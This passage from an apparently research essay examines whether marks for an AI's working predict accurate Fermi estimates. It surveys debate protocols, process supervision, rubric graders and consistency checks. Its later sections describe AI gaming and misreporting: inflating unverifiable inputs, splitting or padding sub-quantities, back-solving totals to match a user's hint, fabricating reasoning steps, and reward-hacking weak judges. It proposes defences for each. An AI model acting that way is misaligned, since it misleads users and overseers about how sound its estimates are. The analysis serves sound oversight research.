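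Alice would do better to offer several sources of evidence for the same claim. Suppose she cites nine experiments, goes by the majority, and says that seven found a saving of at least ten minutes. Three of the seven would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 7/3. If only five of the nine supported her, one mistake would be enough to change it, and ρ would be 5.

Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. They left open how often such evidence exists in practice and whether a human judge could recognise it. Independence is a problem for the daily saving, because nine surveys of workers' guesses could share one error, as could nine experiments that all omit the same kinds of task. A low ρ stops small doubts from growing, but it does not reduce a large shared doubt.

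### How far the proofs reach

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always be made safe by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. The original problem was to tell dishonest arguments that hide a flaw from honest ones that are as long and depend on as many steps, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. Jacob Pfau disagreed, suggesting that most people who knew about the problem had not realised that safety was achievable.

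Barnes's point applies to estimation. A careful product of 30 factors may be the best estimate anyone can make, but the condition excludes this kind of argument. Li and colleagues later proved that better rules alone cannot remove this limit. If a protocol uses human judgments but no knowledge of how people reach them, the number of judgments it needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Barnes still saw some hope, because such arguments might be rare in practice, or a future protocol might detect when the debaters would know where to find a flaw.

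Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the human judge is consistently biased. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. In a debate about the daily saving, a judge who believed workers' own reports would probably side with Alice if she cited them.

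The proofs also assume that Alice and Bob have similar abilities. A commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger. So a developer could not save money by using a small model as Bob to check a frontier model's estimates.

Even where the assumptions hold, training might not produce the behaviour the theory rewards. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play both roles in debates about long reading passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave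 nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale does not fully explain it. Their evidence for this is weak. Models that cannot produce a coherent sub-claim, or judge one from a passage they are given, are a poor test of any debate protocol. The 8-billion-parameter model also completed only 120 rounds of training in four days. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and did not test whether the prover could hide a flaw, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

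## Do good marks for the working predict an accurate total?

Reference checks, structural tests and debates can all find faults in an estimate's working. Finding them helps someone who wants an accurate total only if estimates with fewer faults tend to be closer to the truth. This is simplest to test on AIs that are honestly trying to answer, leaving aside what happens once training rewards the marks themselves.

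### A test with hidden answers

A researcher could start with questions with known answers. Several AIs would answer each question and show their working. Graders who had not seen the known answers would mark the working, and the researcher would compare each mark with the size of the log error in that AI's total. If the marks are useful, high marks should go with small errors.

As with seed questions, neither the AIs nor the graders should be able to look up the answers. Each question also needs an important sub-quantity that the graders can't look up, or the test will show only that people can mark estimates built entirely from published figures. A researcher might ask, for example, how many hours AI saved in an unpublished workplace experiment. The graders could check the number of workers and the length of the experiment, but they would have to judge the AI's estimate of the hours saved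 per worker by its reasoning.

A rank correlation, which compares the order of the marks with the order of the errors, is the safest measure because an ordinary correlation would depend mostly on a few absurd answers. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi questions from 15 small models. The median error was 1.9 orders of magnitude, but the largest was 142.

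Differences in question difficulty can make marks seem to predict accuracy better than they do. Suppose every AI answers an easy question to within 5% and earns a mark of 0.9, while every AI misses a hard question by a factor of 30 and earns 0.5. Across the two questions, higher marks go with smaller errors, but the marks can't be used to distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The researcher therefore has to compare the marks and errors of different answers to each question.

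A second group of graders should see only the question and the total, because graders can recognize some implausible totals without seeing the working. Marks for the working are useful only if they predict accuracy better than the second group's judgments do. Ought's experiment with film reviews included a similar control.

The test does not need a huge sample. A researcher needs about 85 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between marks for the working and the accuracy of the total. But answers to the same question tend to share errors, so a thousand answers to ten questions would not be enough.

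### Fermi questions with worked solutions

REALFP, the collection of real Fermi questions that Kalyan and colleagues published in 2021, supplies some of the materials. It has 928 questions from websites, quizzes and olympiads, each with an answer, a list of supporting facts, and a program, which is a decomposition that a computer can run. For example, to estimate how many litres of water a school uses in a week, the program multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students to get 65,016. Programs typically have two sub-questions, but 176 of them go deeper, with up to ten.

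REALFP has only one program per question, although most questions have many good ones. If someone estimated the school's water use from the number of taps and toilets, their working would have almost nothing in common with the stored program. Kalyan and colleagues therefore considered fully automatic grading of free decompositions "out of reach". Instead, they checked that a model's program ran and scored its total on their olympiad-style scale. They were judging the working by the total, and a grader of the hours-saved estimate has to do the reverse.

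In two of the paper's examples, the accuracy of the total did not reflect the quality of the method. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, a model multiplied "around 10,000 people" in the air by "around 10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, was close enough to the reference answer of 85,090 to score 0.98. Asked how many jelly beans fill a bucket, the same model correctly divided the volume of a bucket by the volume of a bean. But its estimate for the bucket was over a hundred times too small and its estimate for the bean four times too big, so it got 10 beans when the answer was about 5,600. The paper lists the score as 0.00, although its formula gives 0.08.

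Kalyan and colleagues had trained the model, a version of the early language model T5, on the questions. When they gave it the relevant facts, its programs scored 0.36 and its direct answers 0.18. When it had to supply its own facts, its programs scored 0.04 and its direct answers 0.21. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22.

Models have improved considerably since then. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, reported scores of 0.40 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, depending on the prompt. In May 2026, an unnamed frontier model averaged 0.606 on the test in Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026). Its median score was 0.737, so half of its answers were within about a factor of six of the reference answer. It scored 0.608 on questions whose reference solution had at most two steps and 0.602 on those with five or more, so the number of steps barely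 predicted accuracy.

Sentinel also asks people to read the low-scoring answers and decide whether the model was wrong, the reference answer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous. This is a sensible way to repair a benchmark, but it can't show whether good working predicts accuracy, because the reviewers can see the reference answer and its decomposition. They are also reviewing low scores, so they would probably never read an answer like the one about stations in Europe.

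Errors in the answer key would weaken any correlation between marks and accuracy, because a grader who rightly gave full marks would appear to have made a mistake. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the REALFP test questions and flagged 5.5% as possibly having a wrong answer. The answers have also been public since 2021, so a current model may have seen some of them in training.

### What marks for steps predict in mathematics

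Researchers have run much of this test in mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. People marked the first serious mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions written by a model. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's work by predicting whether the steps so far were correct.

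On new problems, 14.1% of the chosen solutions had the wrong final answer. When the system skipped the 30% of problems whose solutions scored lowest, only 2.7% of the remaining answers were wrong, so about 41% of the skipped answers must have been wrong. That is 15 times the rate among the answers it kept, which means marks for the working predicted accuracy very well in this setting.

Uesato and colleagues also compared process supervision with outcome supervision. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model that learned to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their working differed more. When the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the first model's solutions still contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. In one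 solution, the first model correctly calculated how many face masks someone needed but stated that "there are 2 days in a day".

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used harder problems, a stronger model and 800,000 human labels for individual steps. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem. A reward model trained on the step labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. The highest-scoring solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment without this difference.

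This result is especially relevant because the reward model was choosing between solutions to the same problem, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising easy problems. It also did better on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry and physics. But OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said it was unknown how broadly the results would apply outside mathematics.

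Theoretical work also suggests that step labels matter less than these experiments imply. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, provided the training data cover enough of the situations the model will meet. They conclude that the gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms. They also proved that, when outcomes can be checked, an ideal mark for a step is its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected final reward compared with the model's average step.

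This helps anyone who can check outcomes. But nobody can calculate the advantage of choosing half an hour over six minutes in the hours-saved estimate, because that requires knowing the true total.

### Better working with the same accuracy

Even if marks predict which of one model's answers are right, they may be a poor way to choose between models. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to find the best move in a chess position and explain why. A chess engine could check each claim in the explanation, such as a side's chance of winning after a given move. For numerical claims, a model got full credit if its error was within a tolerance and less credit as the error grew, much as a grader might mark the sub-quantities in an estimate.

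These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after three kinds of training:

| Training | Found the best move | Chose the move its own analysis favoured | Average error in win rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31.0 |
| Then rewarding good moves | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45.2 |
| Rewarding good moves and correct claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 21.8 |

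The first model's explanations were better than the second's, but it found the best move less than half as often. A grader who chose between them by their working would pick the less accurate one. The second and third models were almost equally accurate, although the third's explanations were far better. Kim and colleagues found a similar result on GSM8K, where rewarding correct arithmetic raised the share of correct steps from 66% to 91% while accuracy stayed at 76%.

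The written explanation evidently had little to do with how the second model chose its moves. The same could happen with estimates. If a developer trained a model on many Fermi questions with known answers and rewarded only the totals, the model might become an excellent estimator whose written decompositions mostly played no part in producing its totals.

### When the steps are guesses

Steps and answers are unusually closely linked in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step there rarely leads to a right answer. The effect shows in one of their reward models, which was trained only on whether final answers were right. It agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, apparently because spotting bad steps was easier to learn than working out the answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen in other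 fields.

In an estimate, the errors in two wrong inputs can easily cancel. Inputs can also be wrong by different amounts, whereas a mathematical step is usually either valid or not. A daily saving of 0.4 hours, for example, might be 20% too low or exactly right. Labels that stop at the first error would waste information, because the grader can still learn something from an AI's figure for daily users after it gets US employment wrong.

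The larger problem is that a grader may be able to check only the inputs that barely affect the total's accuracy. In the hours-saved estimate, the daily saving accounts for 98% of the variance. Suppose a grader knows the exact errors in the other three inputs but nothing about the daily saving. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on the log scale, the size of the three inputs' combined error has a correlation of only 0.02 with the size of the total's error. If all four inputs were equally uncertain, the correlation would be 0.71.

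Marks for the three known inputs could still predict accuracy if AIs that are careful about employment figures are also careful about daily savings. Only a test on questions with known answers can show whether they are, and a high correlation in mathematics is weak evidence here.

Research on process supervision has mostly avoided such cases. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that it remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. In more open-ended tasks, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers have to estimate whether a step was good from the final outcome. This is circular when nobody will observe the total, unless a grader trained on questions with known outcomes also works on questions without them.

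Omissions make good marks for the working an even weaker predictor of an accurate total. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for judging whether a whole solution had succeeded, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. This training helped in mathematics, but its benefits were smaller and less consistent for AI agents carrying out tasks. The paper attributes this to agents often failing because they skipped an action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no wrong step to find. The hours-saved estimate has the same kind of fault, because it can omit occasional users even if all its numbers are correct.

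### How reliable are the graders?

A mark can't predict accuracy well if another grader would have given a different one. Call the reliability of a set of marks the share of their variance that a second grader would reproduce. If random disagreement is the only problem, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between marks and accuracy would show up as 0.28.

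If there were thousands of estimates to mark, the grader would probably be a language model with a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested such graders on university students' chemistry answers. The marks from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, matched the human graders' marks on 78.0% of the criteria, and on 80.7% when the model was given five marked examples. An older, much smaller model trained specifically for the task had reached 86.8%.

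They also had two models mark long research reports written by AI systems. The models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but they would have agreed on more than half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The models disagreed on about 14% to 15% of the criteria asking for lists or depth, but on 27.9% of those asking for critical analysis. This is a problem for grading estimates, because judging whether half an hour is a reasonable guess is much more useful than checking that an AI has listed its assumptions.

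Graders can also agree with each other while measuring the wrong thing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study that compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Some criteria correlated strongly with conversion and others hardly at all. Averaging the two kinds produces a score that tracks the outcome less well than the useful criteria do. If one criterion has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, and a grader averages it with three unrelated criteria that vary just as much, the correlation falls to 0.25.

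A poor rubric can be worse than none. In another study the survey covers, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a carelessly generated one. In a third, rubrics written by people instead of models improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average over a set of hard comparisons. Models tended to write criteria about format and length while missing unstated requirements. A model's rubric for Fermi estimates might well reward clear headings and stated units but omit a check for whether the formula leaves anyone out.

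The survey also reports a legal benchmark in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while comparing answers in pairs reached 0.91. A grader of estimates might therefore do better to pick the sounder of two workings than to mark each separately. But comparisons show only which estimate is better, so the grader would also need to include some estimates of known accuracy to learn whether the better one is good.

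### When the rubric does not pick a winner

Equal weights and variance weights can rank two AIs' answers to the hours-saved question in opposite orders. A rubric that lists the four inputs without weights therefore does not determine which answer is better.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether AI judges detect this. They gave six open models the exact results of comparing two responses on five criteria. A judge was to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In conflicts, where each response was better on at least one criterion, it was to answer that the rubric did not decide.

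All six judges were correct on every case without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Whenever a judge kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the responses, it had picked the response that won on more criteria. The instructions had explicitly banned choosing by that rule. In the hours-saved estimate, the rule would let the marks on three easy figures outweigh the mark on the half hour.

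Models that reasoned before answering made this error in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. They did less well when they had to read the responses themselves and the rubric gave no rule for conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 such cases. A grader can avoid the problem by having the model score each criterion separately, then using a calculator to combine the scores with published weights.

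The scores would still depend on who gives them. Pan and colleagues took people's own scores on each criterion and named a winner only when the scores left no conflict. The result contradicted the same person's overall preference 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% when they used the average of other people's scores instead. An estimate should be accurate rather than match one person's preference, but two experts could differ just as much over how well the evidence supports a figure of half an hour.

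### Agreement and consistency as marks

Agreement between repeated answers is an attractive mark because it requires neither a reference figure nor a rubric. A grader could ask an AI the same question 30 times and trust the answer more if the totals are close together. This only works if the errors are at least partly independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how independent they are. They split each log error into the model's overall bias, an error shared by all of that model's answers to the question, and random variation between answers. If A is the variance of the shared error across questions and B is the average variance of the random part, the shared fraction is

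ρ = A / (A + B)

The median across the 15 models was 0.906. A team of N answers is then worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For N = 30, that is 1.1. Averaging 30 answers on the log scale reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If each model's answers had been scattered around the truth instead of around a shared mistake, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Asking different models helps somewhat. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers, each from a different model, would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. But none of the 4,928 mixtures of models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how similar their mistakes were.

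Showing models each other's answers also made them agree more without making them more accurate. In one experiment, five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. In another, some models saw their peers' answers before revising, while others saw only their own previous answer. Disagreement fell from 0.22 to 0.05 orders of magnitude in the first group and rose to 0.43 in the second, but the two groups ended up about equally accurate.

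A faulty program sometimes showed models a garbled version of a peer's answer, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results. The study tested only small open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) without extended thinking, which is a bigger limitation. Frontier models may share fewer mistakes or vary more between attempts. On a small set of questions about counting objects in containers, random variation made up more of the error, and averaging 30 answers cut one model's error by 22%.

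Even when models share a large error, a wide spread in their answers could identify the totals to distrust, if they disagree more on the questions they get most wrong. A researcher with millions of model answers to questions whose true answers are known could test this by correlating the spread of answers to each question with the size of the error.

An AI's answers to related questions can also be consistent but wrong. If it gives a treaty a 30% chance of collapsing by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035, at least one answer is wrong. If it says 30% and 40%, the answers are consistent, but both may still be wrong. In the chess experiment, rewarding good moves more than doubled the model's accuracy but made its choices much less consistent with its own analysis.

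### Claude's estimates of task times

The most relevant evidence for the half hour itself comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude estimated that the tasks in the paper's sample of conversations would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help made them about 80% faster. Anthropic checked Claude's estimates using software tasks from Jira, a program that development teams use to track their work.

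According to METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the recorded times on the log scale, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. According to a summary by AI Native Landscape, the rank correlations were closer, at 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for humans, and Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, as the small models did with small and large quantities.

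A correlation of about 0.47 shows that Claude's estimates tend to be higher for tasks that take longer. It doesn't show that the estimates are right on average, which matters more for the national total. If Claude multiplied every estimate by five, the correlation would stay the same but the total would be five times higher.

The saving is also harder to estimate than the time, because it is the difference between two times. If a task is estimated to take 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the estimated saving is 72 minutes. If the task would actually have taken 45 minutes without AI, the saving is 27 minutes, so overestimating that time by a factor of two overestimates the saving by a factor of about 2.7. Anthropic also could not count the time people spent on a task outside the conversation, such as checking Claude's work, which would make the true saving smaller.

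METR tested its own AI judge in a similar way and found a higher correlation, 0.83. But it compared the judge with 34 estimates by its staff, mostly about their own work, rather than with recorded times. The higher figure is weaker evidence of accuracy because the judge and the staff could have made the same mistakes.

Both tests compared final numbers without marking the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's Jira tasks could also be used to mark the reasoning. Claude would break each task into parts, such as reading the code, writing the change and testing it, and estimate the time for each. Graders would mark these breakdowns without seeing the recorded times. The correlation between their marks and Claude's errors would show whether good working predicts accuracy on at least one kind of question close to the half hour.

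## How could a model game the grade, and what would stop it?

Even if grades for the working turn out to predict accuracy on Anthropic's Jira tasks, they may stop doing so once a developer uses them as a training reward and the model starts gaming them. Gaming means raising the grade without making the estimate more accurate. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training makes a habit more common if answers with that habit happen to score higher.

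A grade that ignores the total gives a model no direct reason to inflate that total, but it doesn't discourage inflation either. Something else may push the total up, such as a user who hopes for a large number.

### Small errors in the same direction

Suppose someone asks an AI for the value of the time that AI will save workers worldwide in 2040. It multiplies five uncertain sub-quantities by 230 working days. Here are two sets of made-up values it might use:

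| Sub-quantity | Central guess | 1.6 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use a computer | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Share using AI daily | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tasks per day done with AI | 5 | 8 |
| Minutes saved per task | 10 | 16 |
| Value of an hour's work | $10 | $16 |
| Total per year | $1.4 trillion | $15 trillion |

Nobody could rule out any single figure in the last column, but together they multiply the total by 1.6⁵, or 10.5. Suppose the grader thinks each central guess has a typical log error of 0.2, a factor of 1.6. Each of the higher figures is then one standard deviation too high, and an honest estimator would be at least that far above the centre about one time in six. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √5, or 0.45, so an honest total would be too high by 1.02 or more in log terms only about one time in 90.

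When some of the inputs have reference figures, the grader can test whether the AI's errors tend to push the total in one direction. For each of these inputs, the grader records whether the error raises or lowers the total. (Overstating how many pianos a tuner can tune lowers the number of tuners.) If the AI is unbiased, about half its errors should raise the total. If 80% do, the grader needs about 16 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If only 60% do, the grader needs about 150, and so has to pool errors from many estimates.

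A model could pass this test by getting every checkable input right and inflating only the others. In the hours-saved estimate, that means leaving three inputs alone and raising the half hour. The only way to catch this is to measure the half hour, at least occasionally. A developer could choose a few estimates at random, pay for an experiment on one input in each, and deduct marks for errors. Because the model can't tell which inputs the developer will measure, it would risk losing marks by inflating any of them.

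The penalty would have to be large. Suppose inflating an answer gains 0.1 marks, and the developer measures an input in one estimate out of 50. The penalty must then be at least 4.9 marks to remove the incentive to inflate, on a question that might be worth one mark in total. If the developer also picks the input at random from the four in the formula, the chance of measuring the daily saving falls to one in 200, and the penalty must be about 20 marks. It is therefore better to pick each input with a probability proportional to its share of the variance.

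Random measurement also penalizes honest mistakes. An honest estimate of the daily saving has a typical log error of about 0.4, so one experiment can't show whether the AI inflated its figure by a factor of 1.6 or made an honest mistake. Even if each experiment had a typical error of only 0.15, the developer would need about 27 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting habitual inflation. In each experiment, people may also refuse to give up AI for the tasks where it helps them most, as happened to METR.

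### Splitting the doubtful input

Replacing the half hour with two smaller guesses can hide how large the daily saving has become. Eight tasks a day and 20 minutes saved on each both sound modest, but together they make 2 hours 40 minutes:

160 million × 0.16 × 230 × 8 × 20/60 ≈ 15.7 billion hours

That is more than five times the original total. It would also mean that AI saves daily users about 39% of an average working day, while the survey by Bick and colleagues suggests about 5.5% for users in general.

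The split can also make the estimate look more certain, even though the AI has learned nothing new about how much time people save. If the AI gives each of the two new inputs a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, their product has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.4 for the half hour. The 90% range for the total becomes much narrower, at 8.8 to 28 billion hours, and excludes the original estimate.

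One defence is to fix the structure of the estimate before the AI fills in any values. The AI or a second model proposes the formula and defines every term, and the grader approves it. This stops the AI from splitting an input into factors because their product is convenient.

An experienced estimator can often tell whether a formula will give a high or low total. Suppose five defensible formulas for the same total have independent base-10 log errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Always choosing the formula that gives the highest total adds 0.35 to the log error on average, a factor of 2.2. The grader can avoid this by choosing among the formulas at random or by using all of them.

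An AI can use the same trick within an approved formula if the definitions are vague. If nobody has defined a task, the AI can count every short email as one to reach eight a day, then take the 20 minutes saved per task from people writing reports. The definition should cover every piece of work for which someone used AI, including work where it saved no time. An honest AI may also notice halfway through that its formula leaves out occasional users, and it couldn't correct this if the formula were fixed. It seems best to let the AI revise the formula but make it explain each change and show how it changed the total.

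### Padding with easy facts

If every sub-quantity counts equally, an AI can dilute a bad guess with good ones. It could write the 230 working days as 52 weeks of 5 days, minus 11 public holidays and 19 days of leave, and the half hour as 30 minutes divided by 60. The estimate would then have eight sub-quantities instead of four. If the grader accepts them all except the 30 minutes, the score rises from 0.75 to 0.88, even though the total hasn't changed.

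A model can game software that checks text claim by claim if it pads the text with obvious or repeated facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two language models to write biographies full of such facts, for example that a footballer is a football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which reports the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, first without and then with a filter that removes claims true of almost anyone and keeps only one of each set of repeated claims.

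| Writer | FActScore | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, writing normally | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, stating the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeating itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, stating the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored far higher by stating the obvious than the much more capable Mistral did when writing normally. In another test, Jiang and colleagues put false claims into sound biographies and then added easy sentences. With enough easy sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when the filter was used.

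A checker can be vulnerable even to phrases with no factual content. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes gaming metrics by adding such phrases to summaries, including a sentence stating that the summary agrees with its source. The equivalent in an estimate would be a line stating that the AI has verified all its inputs.

A filter for obvious facts would remove 52 weeks and 60 minutes, but not the employment figure, which is informative and still easy to look up. Weighting marks by each input's share of the variance is a stronger defence. Constants have no variance, so they earn nothing, and the three known inputs earn about 0.02 in total, however finely the AI divides them.

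Variance weights fail if the AI supplies the ranges that determine them. Suppose it gives the employment figure a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale (a 90% range of 75 to 341 million) and the daily saving only 0.05. Employment then accounts for 87% of the variance, so the AI gets 87% of the marks for writing 160 million. Setting the ranges independently of the AI prevents this, but it takes judgement when the input is unfamiliar and the AI invented the formula.

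### Ranges too wide to be wrong

An AI can avoid being wrong about the daily saving by answering "between one minute and eight hours". The total would then be between 0.1 billion and 47 billion hours, a range that almost certainly contains the true figure but is too wide to be useful.

An AI could game a requirement that its 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time by giving an absurdly wide range nine times and an impossible one the tenth. The interval rule used earlier for the share of daily users prevents this by penalizing wide ranges. When the range contains the truth, the penalty is 2.7 points for a range of one minute to eight hours and 1.3 points for a range of 0.11 to 2.3 hours.

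The grader can apply the rule only when the true value is known, so the defence depends on hiding seed questions, which have known answers, among the others. If the AI can't tell which questions are seeds, it has to answer every question as if it might count. But seeds are hard to disguise because they are about things that somebody has measured, such as last year's results from a workplace experiment, while a question about 2060 obviously isn't. Training could therefore produce a model that gives honest ranges for anything measurable and careless ones for everything else.

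A developer can check for this by mixing seeds with ordinary questions and asking a model to pick out the seeds. If it does much better than chance, the seeds need to look more like the ordinary questions. Seeds can also become less useful after training, because the model may have learned their answers. If 5% of 100,000 training questions are seeds, the developer needs 5,000 questions with answers that the model has not seen.

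### Choosing the total first

Back-solving means choosing the total first and finding sub-quantities that produce it. Suppose a user says they expect the answer to be about 10 billion hours. The three known inputs multiply to 5.9 billion, so the AI needs a saving of about 1.7 hours a day. It can assume five tasks a day with 20 minutes saved on each, which gives 9.8 billion hours. The arithmetic is correct, the units cancel, and three of the inputs match published figures.

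Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made up steps to fit an answer. Researchers examined the model's internal computations as it solved problems. When it needed the square root of 0.64, they could see it first computing the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no trace of. When it had a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. The method captures only a fraction of what happens inside a model, so a missing trace doesn't prove that no calculation took place. The backward reasoning is stronger evidence because the researchers observed it directly.

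*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple program could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. This shows that the model already leaned towards an answer, but that answer might still have changed if the reasoning had gone badly.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step mattered. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model looked for a mistake read almost identically. The first made no difference. In the second, the model found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

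Other language models could not reliably pick out the important steps by reading them. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on correct ones. A grader who gives marks for steps that look important may therefore reward steps that did not affect the answer.

Du and colleagues also found that many problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". When the smallest model used its thinking mode, the share of its solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. This doesn't show that the thinking was unnecessary, because a model that can always work out the answer is likely to succeed from the start, even if it needs to do the working. Harder problems almost always had at least one step that mattered. The experiment used small models on mathematics problems, so it is weak evidence of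 how often a frontier model back-solves an estimate.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the term "necessity" for the property that this kind of test measures. But a back-solved estimate passes the test. If the grader changes the daily saving from 1.7 hours to half an hour, the total falls from 10 billion to 2.9 billion, as it should. The test doesn't detect that the AI chose the daily saving to fit the total.

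A better test is to vary the hint by asking the same question in separate conversations, mentioning 1 billion hours in one, 10 billion in another and nothing in a third. If the daily saving changes with the hint, the AI is back-solving. Alternatively, the grader can give each sub-quantity to a separate estimator who sees neither the hint nor the total, as in the experiments with separate conversations.

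Separate estimators can all learn to round up without communicating if a developer trains them together as copies of one model and rewards them for a large total. Four copies that each round up by 25% raise the total by a factor of 2.4. The developer can reduce this risk by rewarding each estimator only for its own input, but that requires some way to grade the half hour.

When an AI picks a total first and then chooses inputs to match, the total may still be quite accurate if the AI's first guess is better than its guesses at the parts, as it was for the small models that multiplied their factors with a calculator. But the decomposition then provides no evidence for the total, even though a reader who sees four reasonable inputs and a reasonable total will think they support each other.

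### Writing that pleases the judge

When a language model grades the working, the model being trained can learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. This happened in several 2026 studies that used rubrics for medical and scientific questions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model using marks from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge. Three frontier models then checked its answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly accepted by GPT-4o-mini that all three frontier models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

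Weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about a third of the cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted one that was only on the right topic. If a rubric for estimates required "a range for the daily saving, with evidence", such a judge could accept a range with no evidence, or accept a survey about some other use of AI as the evidence.

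Better judges did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After training with the stronger judge on medical questions, frontier models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

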